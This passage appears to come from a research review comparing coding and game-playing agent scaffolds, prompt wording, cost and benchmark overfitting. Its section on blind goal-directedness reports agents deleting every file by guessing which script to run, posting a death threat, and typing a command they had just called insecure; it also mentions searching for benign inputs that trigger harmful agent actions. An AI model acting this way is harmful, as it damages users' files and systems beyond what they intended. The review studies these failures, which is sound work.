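A small average difference can also result from large effects that cancel out. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that a model works best in its own maker's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent kit, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex kit, and both also ran in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from any company. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted the same 80 private programming tasks, which the models could not have seen in training.

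The maker's scaffold was 1.25 points behind for Opus and 1.25 points ahead for GPT-5.5, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. But the Opus average combines a 9.0-point deficit on 61 tasks from real code repositories with a 23.7-point lead on 19 contest problems:

$$\frac{61 \times (-9.0) + 19 \times 23.7}{80} \approx -1.2$$

Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and describes the pattern as something to test in a new experiment. The 80 tasks also weren't typical, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which the two companies' own scaffolds had disagreed in an earlier round. Those 24 made up 30% of the final set but only 9% of the original 256. The results are also harder to interpret because a 20-minute time limit cut off 81 runs, 22 of which had already produced a correct repair.

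In ShellBench, the largest study of this kind, Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five scaffolds over 53,100 runs. The models' average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the scaffolds' averages ranged only from 42.9% (Claude Code) to 45.2% (OpenClaw). Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, but it beat the second-placed scaffold, Pi, by only a hundredth of a point.

The gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was typically 6.2 points, and 9.9 points for the five strongest models. Claude Code accounted for much of this gap. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 62.6% and 64.7% in the other four scaffolds but 53.2% in Claude Code, where OpenAI's models made more than twice their average number of tool calls across the scaffolds. The DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had their best scores in Claude Code, so it does not suit only Claude.

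The grading also affects these small differences. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and many tasks require the agent to name the files it relied on. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they left out a source. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. Such omissions matter to a company that needs an audit trail, but they have little to do with the agent's ability to find the right restaurant.

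### Cost per solved task

When two scaffolds solve about the same number of tasks, the choice between them may depend on price. The useful measure is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of solved tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 cost nearly the same per attempt in all three scaffolds that Liu and Han tested. With GLM-5.3-Flash, however, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, the five additional solutions cost about 25 yuan each.

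The cost depends on the instructions sent with every call, how much history the scaffold keeps, and how many steps the model takes, so a short prompt doesn't guarantee a low cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent was the lightest scaffold but used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and never shortens the history.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a much larger difference. They ran two models on 50 command-line tasks, once per task in each of three open-source scaffolds. For either model, the scaffolds' success rates were within 8 points of one another, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another of the scaffolds. They consider the ratio robust, although they say differences in how scaffolds count tokens may contribute to it.

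Differences in how tokens are counted probably explain much of the gap. With one model, Goose's reported total works out to about 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode, and 750 tokens would hardly hold the instructions that a scaffold resends every turn. Arjmandi's first manuscript contained a similar error. Some agent kits include reused text in their count of input tokens and others don't, and treating them alike inflated the cost of the neutral scaffold. In the corrected figures, that scaffold cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own, but 58 runs left no usage record, so it is uncertain even which scaffold cost more.

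ShellBench suggests that the choice of model often affects cost more than the choice of scaffold does. An average run cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw, even though the two scaffolds had equal scores. The difference between models was larger, with GPT-6.1 Sol costing $0.19 a run and GPT-6 Astra $1.10, though their success rates were only 1.1 points apart.

### Stronger and weaker models

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of scaffolds does not simply shrink as models improve, as it should if scaffolds only make up for what models do badly. Six models worked through streams of tasks while another model rewrote parts of the scaffold, mainly skills, based on what had gone right and wrong so far. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (a test of tool use) and SkillsBench (a test of work with skills). The fourth column,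 calculated from the paper's results, is the gain on SWE-bench as a share of the tasks the model had failed at first.

| Model | SWE-bench, first scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed | Gain on MCP-Atlas | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 5% | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 24% | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 21% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
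| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 7% | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 10% | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 10% | 3.6 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench, the mid-strength models gained most. Lin and colleagues attribute the strong models' small gains to a ceiling, since these models already solved most tasks. That seems to be only part of the reason, because the new scaffold also removed a smaller share of the strong models' remaining failures (fourth column).

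A model needs some ability to benefit from help. On SkillsBench, the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, had the most room to improve but improved little. It opened a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. In one case it identified the right skill but put the request to open it inside a larger command, which the scaffold didn't recognise. When it opened a skill, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus, and it drifted further from the instructions as the work went on.

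Which model gains most depends on the benchmark. On SkillsBench it was Haiku, which is in the stronger half of the models on SWE-bench but initially solved only 5.8% of the SkillsBench tasks. This fits the idea that scaffolds help most with tasks somewhat beyond a model's reach. The smallest gains in the table are uncertain because each is the best of three results, one for each model that rewrote the scaffold, and picking the best favours lucky runs. If reruns have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three equally good results is on average about 1.3 points too high, which is half of Opus's gain on SWE-bench.

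Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested six models, most of them small or older, on 24 simple file tasks with short, medium or strict instructions, and found no consistent pattern in how scores changed as the instructions became stricter. The experiment varied only the prompt, not the rest of the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 95.8% with the short instructions to 66.7% with the strict ones because it began adding explanations when the task called for only data. One model with 2 billion parameters scored 0%, 58.3% and 4.2% with the short, medium and strict instructions, while another of the same size scored 91.7% with all three. Each score comes from a single run in which one task is worth more than 4 points, so only the largest differences are meaningful, but they are enough to show that size is a poor guide to how a model will respond.

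The scaffold also matters for the newest models. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three leading models in ShellBench, as the controller of a robot. The model completed 35% of 60 tasks when it called the robot's tools directly and 67% in a scaffold made for robot control. The rate reached 85% when the scaffold could hand control to a separate robot model, but this last comparison does not hold the model fixed. *Fragments* (2026), a note on software development, reports that attention to scaffolds reduces token use and makes weaker models useful.

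### Why the results differ

The quality of the starting scaffold is probably the biggest reason for the disagreement. The 25-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 started from the bare official scaffold, whereas Liu and Han started from products that developers use every day. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when barely connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when connected properly, so comparing scaffolds can end up measuring how carefully each one was connected.

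The same scaffold change can make a large or small difference on the same kind of task, depending on the size of the context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested a change that shortens old tool results as the window fills up and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a window of only 20,480 tokens, the agent solved 72 of 169 bugs with the change and 43 without it. With a wide window, the results were close. The small window is an extreme case, since Claude Code's opening text alone would have filled four-fifths of it, but this case can arise when people run small models on their own computers.

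How much the scaffold matters also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The figure is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, and 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark, although the second estimate is very uncertain. On coding tasks, a shell already gives a model most of what it needs, but on web or robotics tasks, the scaffold has to translate between the model and the web page or robot arm, and it can do this well or badly.

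Some researchers think that each scaffold has its own strengths, even where the totals are equal. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of CORE-Bench, choosing the best scaffold for each task afterwards gave both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a perfect score. But keeping the best of several attempts would raise scores somewhat even if the scaffolds were identical. Liu and Han used their reruns to check whether such strengths persist. Among the tasks on which two scaffolds disagreed both times, the same scaffold won both times in five cases and the winner changed in seven, about what chance would produce. The sample is tiny and covers only two models, but the CORE-Bench result has not passed a similar test.

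A scaffold can add little when the model already solves most of the tasks. Opus 5.5 solved at least 93% of Liu and Han's larger set in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added more than 7 points. By contrast, *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that automatic scaffold edits raised GLM-5's score from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, with the same tools and budget.

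Whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores also depends on what a study includes, so the percentages from one study don't apply to agents in general. In ShellBench, the model accounts for 95.7% of the variation and the scaffold for 0.4%, but that comparison includes models that rarely succeed. Among the five strongest models, the shares are 65.6% and 16.5%, and the rest comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold and from chance. Gundlach and colleagues used more varied scaffolds, accounted for price, and found that scaffolds explained more than models.

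Finally, a scaffold can improve an agent's first attempts but reduce the number of hard questions it solves over many attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) optimised a scaffold for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. With one attempt per question, Qwen3-8B in this scaffold outperformed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the original one. The optimised scaffold also helped on the first attempt at hard questions, but when the agent had 128 attempts at each, it solved fewer of them than with the original scaffold.

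## How far instructions alone improve agents in interactive tasks

Most of the comparisons so far changed tools, memory or control code as well as the prompt, so they don't show how much wording alone can achieve. Wording can help a lot on question-answering tasks, as the 18-word skill for SQuAD did by correcting the answer format. Performance on interactive tasks is harder to improve this way because the agent has to keep applying an instruction over hundreds of moves, in situations the instruction's writer did not foresee.

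### One instruction in three environments

The cleanest test is Rodionov's experiment from autumn 2026, which ran two versions of a Codex-based agent in three environments. Both versions had the same code and tools, and they differed in a single instruction. The original instruction was to continue until the task was complete. The new one was to continue as long as the agent could proceed confidently, and to "stop and report it back to me" if anything made it unsure.

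The "me" in the instruction was a short script, and no person read the reports. The script replied by telling the agent to keep working towards its goal and to reread the description of the environment if it needed a reminder. The agent then resumed the same conversation with its files intact. The script sent the same reply when an agent with the original wording stopped early, so the new wording affected only when the agent was likely to stop.

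The first environment was the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The second was AGI Maze, in which the agent explores a grid without seeing the walls. It must find a key, a treasure and the only exit, and walking into a wall still counts as a step. Rivers carry the agent two cells downstream, and a pit sends it to another pit. Rodionov used 106 mazes and gave full marks for finishing within 70% of the benchmark's step budget, partial marks for a slower solution, and none for failure. The third was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks.

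The table shows average scores in per cent over two or three complete runs, with the original instruction first and the new one second.

| Model and reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-3 | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 → 34.9 | 50.9 → 51.6 | 79.4 → 80.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 → 52.4 | 63.3 → 66.7 | 82.8 → 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 → 77.3 | 60.4 → 63.3 | 84.3 → 86.5 |
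| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 → 91.0 | 69.4 → 71.9 | 86.9 → 85.4 |

On ARC-AGI-3, the new instruction added 1.4 to 7.3 points. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.5 finished about eight games per run instead of about four. Rodionov ran AGI Maze both with and without a set of tutorials beforehand, which gave eight comparisons. The new instruction raised the score in seven of them, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. On Terminal-Bench, it raised some scores and lowered others, never by more than the equivalent of two tasks.

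With so few runs, some of these gains are uncertain. GPT-5.5 at the extra-high setting scored 58.5%, 49.5% and 49.1% on ARC-AGI-3 with the new instruction, and 50.2%, 52.5% and 48.6% with the old one, so the average gain there comes from one good run. At the high setting, every run with the new instruction beat every run with the old. Rodionov developed the wording on ARC-AGI-3, which may inflate the results there, but did not use AGI Maze to choose it. If the instruction made no difference, a split of at least seven to one in either direction would occur about 7% of the time.

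Changing the wording also has a small effect compared with the rest of the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the same public games in ARC Prize's official scaffold. Before any change in wording, Rodionov's agent, which could write files and run code, scored between 70.8% and 89.6% with the same model, depending on the reasoning setting.

### Better procedure or more thinking

The new instruction improved results but also raised the cost, which Rodionov measured by weighting tokens roughly by price. The increase was 2% to 52% on ARC-AGI-3 and 7% to 40% on AGI Maze.

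The pause may help the agent abandon a failing approach and return to the rules. But describing a difficulty is also a form of reasoning, so the instruction may just make the agent think more when it is stuck. Extra thinking is especially valuable on both game benchmarks, which penalize moves but not thinking. Terminal-Bench doesn't reward using fewer moves, and the instruction made little difference there. This fits the second explanation, although agents may also have run into fewer ambiguities on the command line.

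The evidence on whether extra computation explains the higher scores is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol at the extra-high setting gained 6.5 points while using only 2% more tokens, so extra computation can hardly explain that gain. But GPT-5.5's one good run at the extra-high setting used 27 million weighted tokens, against about 17 million for each of its other two runs. This doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the higher score, because an agent that gets further in a game plays more levels and so uses more tokens.

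A stricter comparison would have given the original agent the same token budget, or interrupted it equally often at random moments. Random interruptions would show whether it matters that the agent chooses when to stop.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

Rodionov also compared the general agent with one specialised for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent files its observations by level and attempt, must keep a written account of how the game works, and uses a script to restart lost games. It receives no extra facts about the games. The general agent could have organised its work in the same way, since it had a file system and was invited in its prompt to rearrange its observations. Even with the new instruction, it scored 7 to 19 points lower than the specialised agent.

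To find out where some of this difference came from, Rodionov changed how the general agent handled a lost game. When a game ends in defeat, the player has to reset the level to try again. The general agent's description of the environment already explained this, and advised against resetting at any other time because a reset counts as a move. In the follow-up, the prompt forbade the agent to reset and told it to report the defeat. The script then reset the level and returned control. The agent learned nothing new about the game, but the score rose in every configuration:

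| Model and reasoning setting | Stop and report | With scripted resets | Specialised agent | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 34% |

The agent therefore already had the rule but did not get its full benefit. It may have reset at the wrong times, or started again without considering why it had lost. Scripted resets also force a pause after each defeat, so extra computation could contribute to the gain. With GPT-5.5, they doubled or tripled the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised it by only 5% to 11% and still added 2.4 to 7.3 points, so more reliable use of the rule is a more likely explanation for that model.

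This is a reason for builders to put a rule into control code when the agent should apply it the same way every time. It doesn't apply to rules that need judgement. For example, Rodionov points out that a capable agent could save moves by resetting a hopeless attempt before the game ends, which the script never does.

The specialised agent's lead over the general agent shrinks from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. The specialised agent closed 28% of the gap between the general agent's score and 100% at the weakest setting, and 76% at the strongest. By that measure, the better model benefited more from the specialised scaffold, although the smaller lead in points could be cited as evidence that scaffolds go out of date.

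Practice did not reliably help either. In the tutorial version of AGI Maze, the agent solved seven practice mazes with the whole map visible before attempting the test maze with the map hidden. GPT-5.5 did worse after the tutorials in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained a little over 2 points at the extra-high setting, while at the highest setting one version of the agent gained 1.4 points and the other lost 1.3. Practising with a visible map may have encouraged habits that fail without one, or the record of the seven earlier mazes may have distracted the agent. Rodionov did not test these explanations.

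### Telling agents not to act blindly

Stopping when in doubt matters even more for an agent that operates somebody's computer, because carrying on can do damage. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) describe what they call blind goal-directedness, an agent's tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 desktop tasks to elicit it.

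A third of the tasks look harmless until the agent sees the context. In one, the user asks the agent to copy the contents of a file into a comment on a colleague's post, and the file contains a death threat. Another third leave out information the agent needs. In one of these, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the names and ran a script that deleted every file. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving every user full access to them.

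Another model judged whether the agent tried to produce the undesired result in each attempt and whether it succeeded. On average, the nine models tried in 80.8% of tasks and succeeded in 41.3% of all tasks. Small models often failed, but they tried about as often as most of the large ones, so their apparent safety came from lack of skill.

Shayegani and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. The contextual addition told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and similar matters. The reflective addition also told it to pause before every step and review what it had done so far. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent still set out to produce the undesired result.

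| Model | Ordinary prompt | Contextual | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 52.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Average of all nine models | 80.8% | 65.2% | 61.4% |

A few sentences produced these large improvements, especially for Claude Opus 4. But even with the reflective prompt, agents still completed the undesired action in 27.3% of tasks on average. Newer models did not always improve more. GPT-5 improved by 24 points, while the older GPT-4.1 improved by 40.

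In some of the remaining failures, which resemble the problem with resets, the prompt led the model to notice what was wrong with a request, but the model did not act on it. With the contextual prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, named a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command anyway. With the reflective prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition would not fit on a 54-gigabyte disk, but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

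The rates do not indicate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues discarded tasks that did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The benchmark also has no ordinary tasks for comparison, so it can't show whether the added prompts make agents refuse or delay work they should do.

Nobody appears to have published scores on this benchmark for models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but other researchers are still studying the problem. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) presents an automatic way to find small changes to harmless instructions that make computer-use agents act harmfully. In September, *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, reported that many failures occurred when agents carried on instead of pausing, asking for clarification or adapting to a correction.

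### Extra steps and second thoughts

A prompt can also add a reasoning step before the model acts. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested one such step that had already helped people.

In this task, a student moves down a network of circles, collecting the points in each, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the student's route, and may reveal one connection. Suppose the student earns 4 points in total, including 1 from the last circle. If the circle before it also leads to one worth 3, revealing that connection raises the total to 6. A good teacher has to infer which connections the student doesn't know, rather than just point to the circles worth the most.

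During 15 practice rounds, some models first had to mark three connections that the student probably didn't know. Others had to mark three connections between high-value circles, and a third group taught without an extra step. All the models then taught five more networks without any extra step. When people had done the same experiment, marking the unknown connections improved their teaching, even after they stopped doing it.

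The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve. Several taught worse, particularly after marking the high-value connections. Most of the 12 models had taught nearly optimally without help, so they had little room to improve. The final rounds also measure whether a benefit lasts, which most builders don't need because they can leave a useful step in the prompt. But some models taught worse even in the practice rounds, immediately after completing the step. Harootonian and colleagues conclude that following an added instruction and using its result are separate abilities in these models.

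Asking an agent to reconsider halfway through a task has a similar weakness. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks from ALFWorld up to a chosen point, then tried different continuations from that state. In four small probes, they prompted the model either to reflect and choose another action or to replan its next steps. Each probe covered eight states and used a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

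In the most successful probe, the model completed the task from three of the eight states after replanning, but in two of those three it did no better than when it carried on without replanning. Without the replay, a researcher might have credited the prompt with three rescues. In the other three probes, the prompt never did better than carrying on. Giving up was the best choice in five or six of the eight states, since it at least avoided further steps.

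Eight states are very few, but a larger experiment by Zhang and colleagues had a similar result. Across 240 test states, having the same model replan was the best option 11% of the time, and handing the task to the stronger GPT-5.4 was best 35% of the time. When a small model is already in trouble, switching to a better model evidently helps more than asking the same one to think again. Neither experiment shows how today's strongest models would respond to being asked to think again.

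### Learning by trying things out

Research on exploration has studied the gap between knowing and doing for longer. Exploration means trying uncertain options to learn whether they are better than familiar ones. Researchers often study it with a multi-armed bandit, a game named after slot machines. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a version with five buttons. One pays out 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and the player doesn't know which is which.

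A player who tries each button once and then always presses the one with the best average so far can easily miss the best button. It pays nothing on the first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the others pays with probability 1 − 0.6⁴. If both happen, the best button's average stays at zero while another's stays above zero, so the player never returns to it. The probability of this is

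$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 0.35$$

GPT-4 behaved much like this player when given only a basic prompt. In more than 60% of runs, it pressed the best button at most a few times and then never pressed it again.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues built 32 prompts from five choices, such as whether to hint at the need to explore and whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, only one setup worked well. It gave GPT-4 the hint, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the raw history with the number of presses and the average payout for each button. The same setup failed with the raw history. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they tested only some of the prompts on it, so another might also have worked.

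Even the one success did not come from instructions alone, because a program outside the model calculated the averages. Summarizing the results this way is easy with five buttons, but in a more complicated environment, an agent may try each option only once or twice, and deciding what to put in the summary is itself a hard problem.

A year later, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. With ten buttons and 50 moves, the models tried only a quarter of the buttons when they answered directly. Prompting them to reason step by step raised this to 65% for the two larger models, but they mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten moves. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the button with the best rewards so far.

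Schmied and colleagues then trained the models by rewarding reasoning that led to higher payouts. The models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, but still explored less well than they could have. This supports the view that closing some gaps requires changing the model, at least for models of that size and generation.

Results with newer models are mixed. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found reasoning models the most promising at using what they had already learned, but too slow or expensive for many practical purposes. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews later experiments in which models that reason before answering behaved more like people in simple bandit games, but still struggled to explore deliberately in more complex ones. In another experiment it describes, having the model carry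 out an established exploration algorithm worked much better than relying on a prompt to make it explore.

Telling an agent to explore is of limited use if it has lost track of what it has tried. The strongest current models can clearly explore, since every ARC-AGI-3 game begins with finding out what the controls do. But GPT-6 Astra's scores on those games depended heavily on whether the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning, much as GPT-4's success with the buttons depended on a summary of its earlier presses.

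Wording can also influence exploration in unintended ways. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meaning of the options biases how models choose between exploring and sticking with what they know. Giving one button a more attractive name may therefore change how often the agent tries it, even if the payouts stay the same.

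## Whether gains carry over to new tasks and other models

A builder who improves an agent on one set of tasks usually hopes it will do better elsewhere too. Suppose a new prompt helps the coding agent fix bugs in the date library. The gain might carry over to bugs in similar libraries that the builder never looked at, to a different environment such as a spreadsheet, or to a different model in the same scaffold. A gain that carries over in one of these ways may not carry over in the others. For example, Rodionov's instruction to stop when unsure raised most scores in two game environments but made little difference on the command line.

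### One scaffold, two new games

The best-known failure to transfer comes from the preparations for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and later tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A Duke University team built one that lets the model run Python code to pick out what it needs from its past moves and screens. With it, the agent solved all three games in about as many moves as people. *ARC-AGI-3* gives Claude Opus 4.6's scores on two other games:

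| Game | No added scaffold | Duke scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize draws two conclusions. First, Opus 4.6 nearly mastered TR87 once it had the scaffold, so the text format of the screens can't have been what stopped it before. Second, a handcrafted approach works on the games its builders have seen and fails on others. The Decoder accordingly calls TR87 a known environment and BP35 an unfamiliar one.

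But TR87 is not one of the three games that ARC Prize names as the basis for the scaffolds. If that list is complete, both games were new to the Duke team, and the scaffold transferred to TR87 but not to BP35. BP35 may have been harder for the models of the time. Symbolica (2026) had also solved the three early games, using a quite different scaffold, and when it ran all 25 games in March, it scored 69.21% on TR87 and 0.22% on BP35. Its scores average 34% on the three early games and 36% on the other 22. These averages show no sign of an advantage on familiar games, though they don't rule one out, because the games vary in difficulty.

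The conclusion about perception is also secure only for TR87, because a model that scores zero on BP35 either way might be misreading the screen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well agents do on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 later scored 100% on BP35 in He's scaffold, which shows the game as images. This doesn't settle the question, because both the model and the scaffold had changed.

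### Scaffolds that worked across many games

The idea behind the Duke scaffold has proved more useful than its score on BP35 suggests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the winning agent from Tufa Labs as similar to the Duke scaffold. Several later scaffolds, including an open-source, general-purpose one from Strands Agents, reached nearly 100% across all 25 public games with Opus 5.

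*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent starts without rules or game-specific tools, and saves notes and short programs as it plays. From time to time, a separate model call uses the record of the game to rewrite the agent's prompt, notes and programs. This scaffold scored 20.54% on the public games for $774. Hermes, another scaffold that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model for $5,674.

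Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness (70 versus 64), but on those levels it took about 15 times as many moves as the human baseline, while Continual Harness took 1.5 times as many. In Continual Harness, 62% of moves came from saved programs, whereas the agent in Hermes kept writing similar code from scratch. The two agents had different stopping rules, which may account for some of the difference in levels completed and moves taken.

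Continual Harness had earlier played Pokémon Red and Emerald, and its design carried over to ARC-AGI-3, a very different kind of game, with three adjustments. For example, Karten's team triggered the rewriting after every lost game and completed level.

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes overfitting to particular games from overfitting to the whole domain. ARC Prize released an extreme example of the first, a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A scaffold full of general advice for grid puzzles would be an example of the second. It could do well on new puzzles and still be useless for office work.

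### Scaffolds that models write

Models can now do the builder's job of reading an agent's results, editing its scaffold, testing the new version and repeating. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on held-out tasks, which the editing model never sees. The editing model could study full results on one set of tasks and see only total scores on another, and then had to nominate a final version to be tested on the held-out tasks.

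The table gives the hidden-test scores for the strongest and weakest of the five editing models, both working in OpenCode. The scores are calculated from the gains that Ursekar and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Edited by Claude Opus 5 | Edited by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 34% | 76% | 43% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46% | 72% | 47% |
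| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 24% | 46% | 27% |

Opus 5's gains clearly carried over to new tasks from the same benchmarks. Terra's gains on the last two benchmarks are within the noise. The starting scaffolds were also deliberately simple, which left a lot of room for improvement. The one for OfficeQA had about 130 lines of code and three tools. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that, on this benchmark, an improved simple scaffold still scores lower than the mature OpenCode with the same model and held-out tasks.

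In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine models each edited a starting scaffold to produce a single version that would work on five benchmarks of web search, office work and general assistance. Each model could test its edits on 160 tasks before its final version was scored on 448 others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed the tasks with every scaffold. It scored 29.7 with the starting scaffold and 46.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's version, close to the 47.5 it reached with scaffolds that people had built for each domain.

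About four-fifths of that gain came from search. The starting scaffold offered only a shell and a way to submit an answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for searching the web and cleaning up pages. Scores on office work rose by only 3.2 points. The gains are probably also larger than a builder would see on ordinary tasks, because Huang and colleagues removed tasks on which better scaffolds did not tend to score higher. They ran each experiment once. Several models produced a good version of the scaffold early and then made it worse with later edits.

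Searching for a better scaffold may not be worthwhile even if it produces a real gain on new tasks, because simpler methods might do as well with a similar budget. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scaffold editing with simpler methods that spent a comparable budget on extra computation for the tasks themselves. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, scaffold editing did not beat the simpler methods, and its improvements generalised poorly to held-out tasks. Wang and colleagues also criticise earlier work for tuning scaffolds with test results from the same benchmarks it used to report scores.

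### The best of twenty equal prompts

Tuning on a benchmark can produce an apparent gain even if no version is better than any other. Suppose a builder writes twenty prompts and tries each on the same 50 tasks. All the prompts are equally good, and with any of them the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. A prompt's measured score then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

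or about 7 points. The highest of twenty such scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value:

$$50 + 1.87 \times 7.1 \approx 63$$

The builder picks the prompt with the highest score and reports 63%, an apparent gain of 13 points over the original prompt. On 50 new tasks, the chosen prompt will score 50% on average, the same as the original.

The effect is smaller when many tasks are either very easy or too hard for the agent. If the agent always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves another 20, and has an even chance on the remaining ten, the winner scores about 6 points too high. Adding tasks also reduces the effect. If the agent has an even chance on every task, the excess falls from 13 points with 50 tasks to about 4 with 500.

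If some of the prompts really are better, the top scorer will tend to be one of them, so picking it is still sensible. But its winning score will be too high on average. In most of the HarnessOpt-Bench runs, the submitted scaffold's score on the hidden test was lower than the best score during the search. Picking a scaffold that scored well partly by luck would produce this pattern, but so would a harder test set, and Ursekar and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

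Overfitting can also come from real features of a benchmark, such as the recurring answer option that one of Jin and colleagues' skills instructed the agent to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold in Evo-Bench sorts tasks by type and has separate procedures for APEX-Agents and GDPval, the two office benchmarks in the test. This tailoring also raises scores on new tasks from the same benchmarks, so a builder needs a different benchmark to test whether the scaffold helps with office work in general.

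### From one benchmark to another

*Harmony Harness* (2026) tuned a scaffold on one of two benchmarks for writing secure code, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, then ran it unchanged on the other. The scores count only code that both works and is secure.

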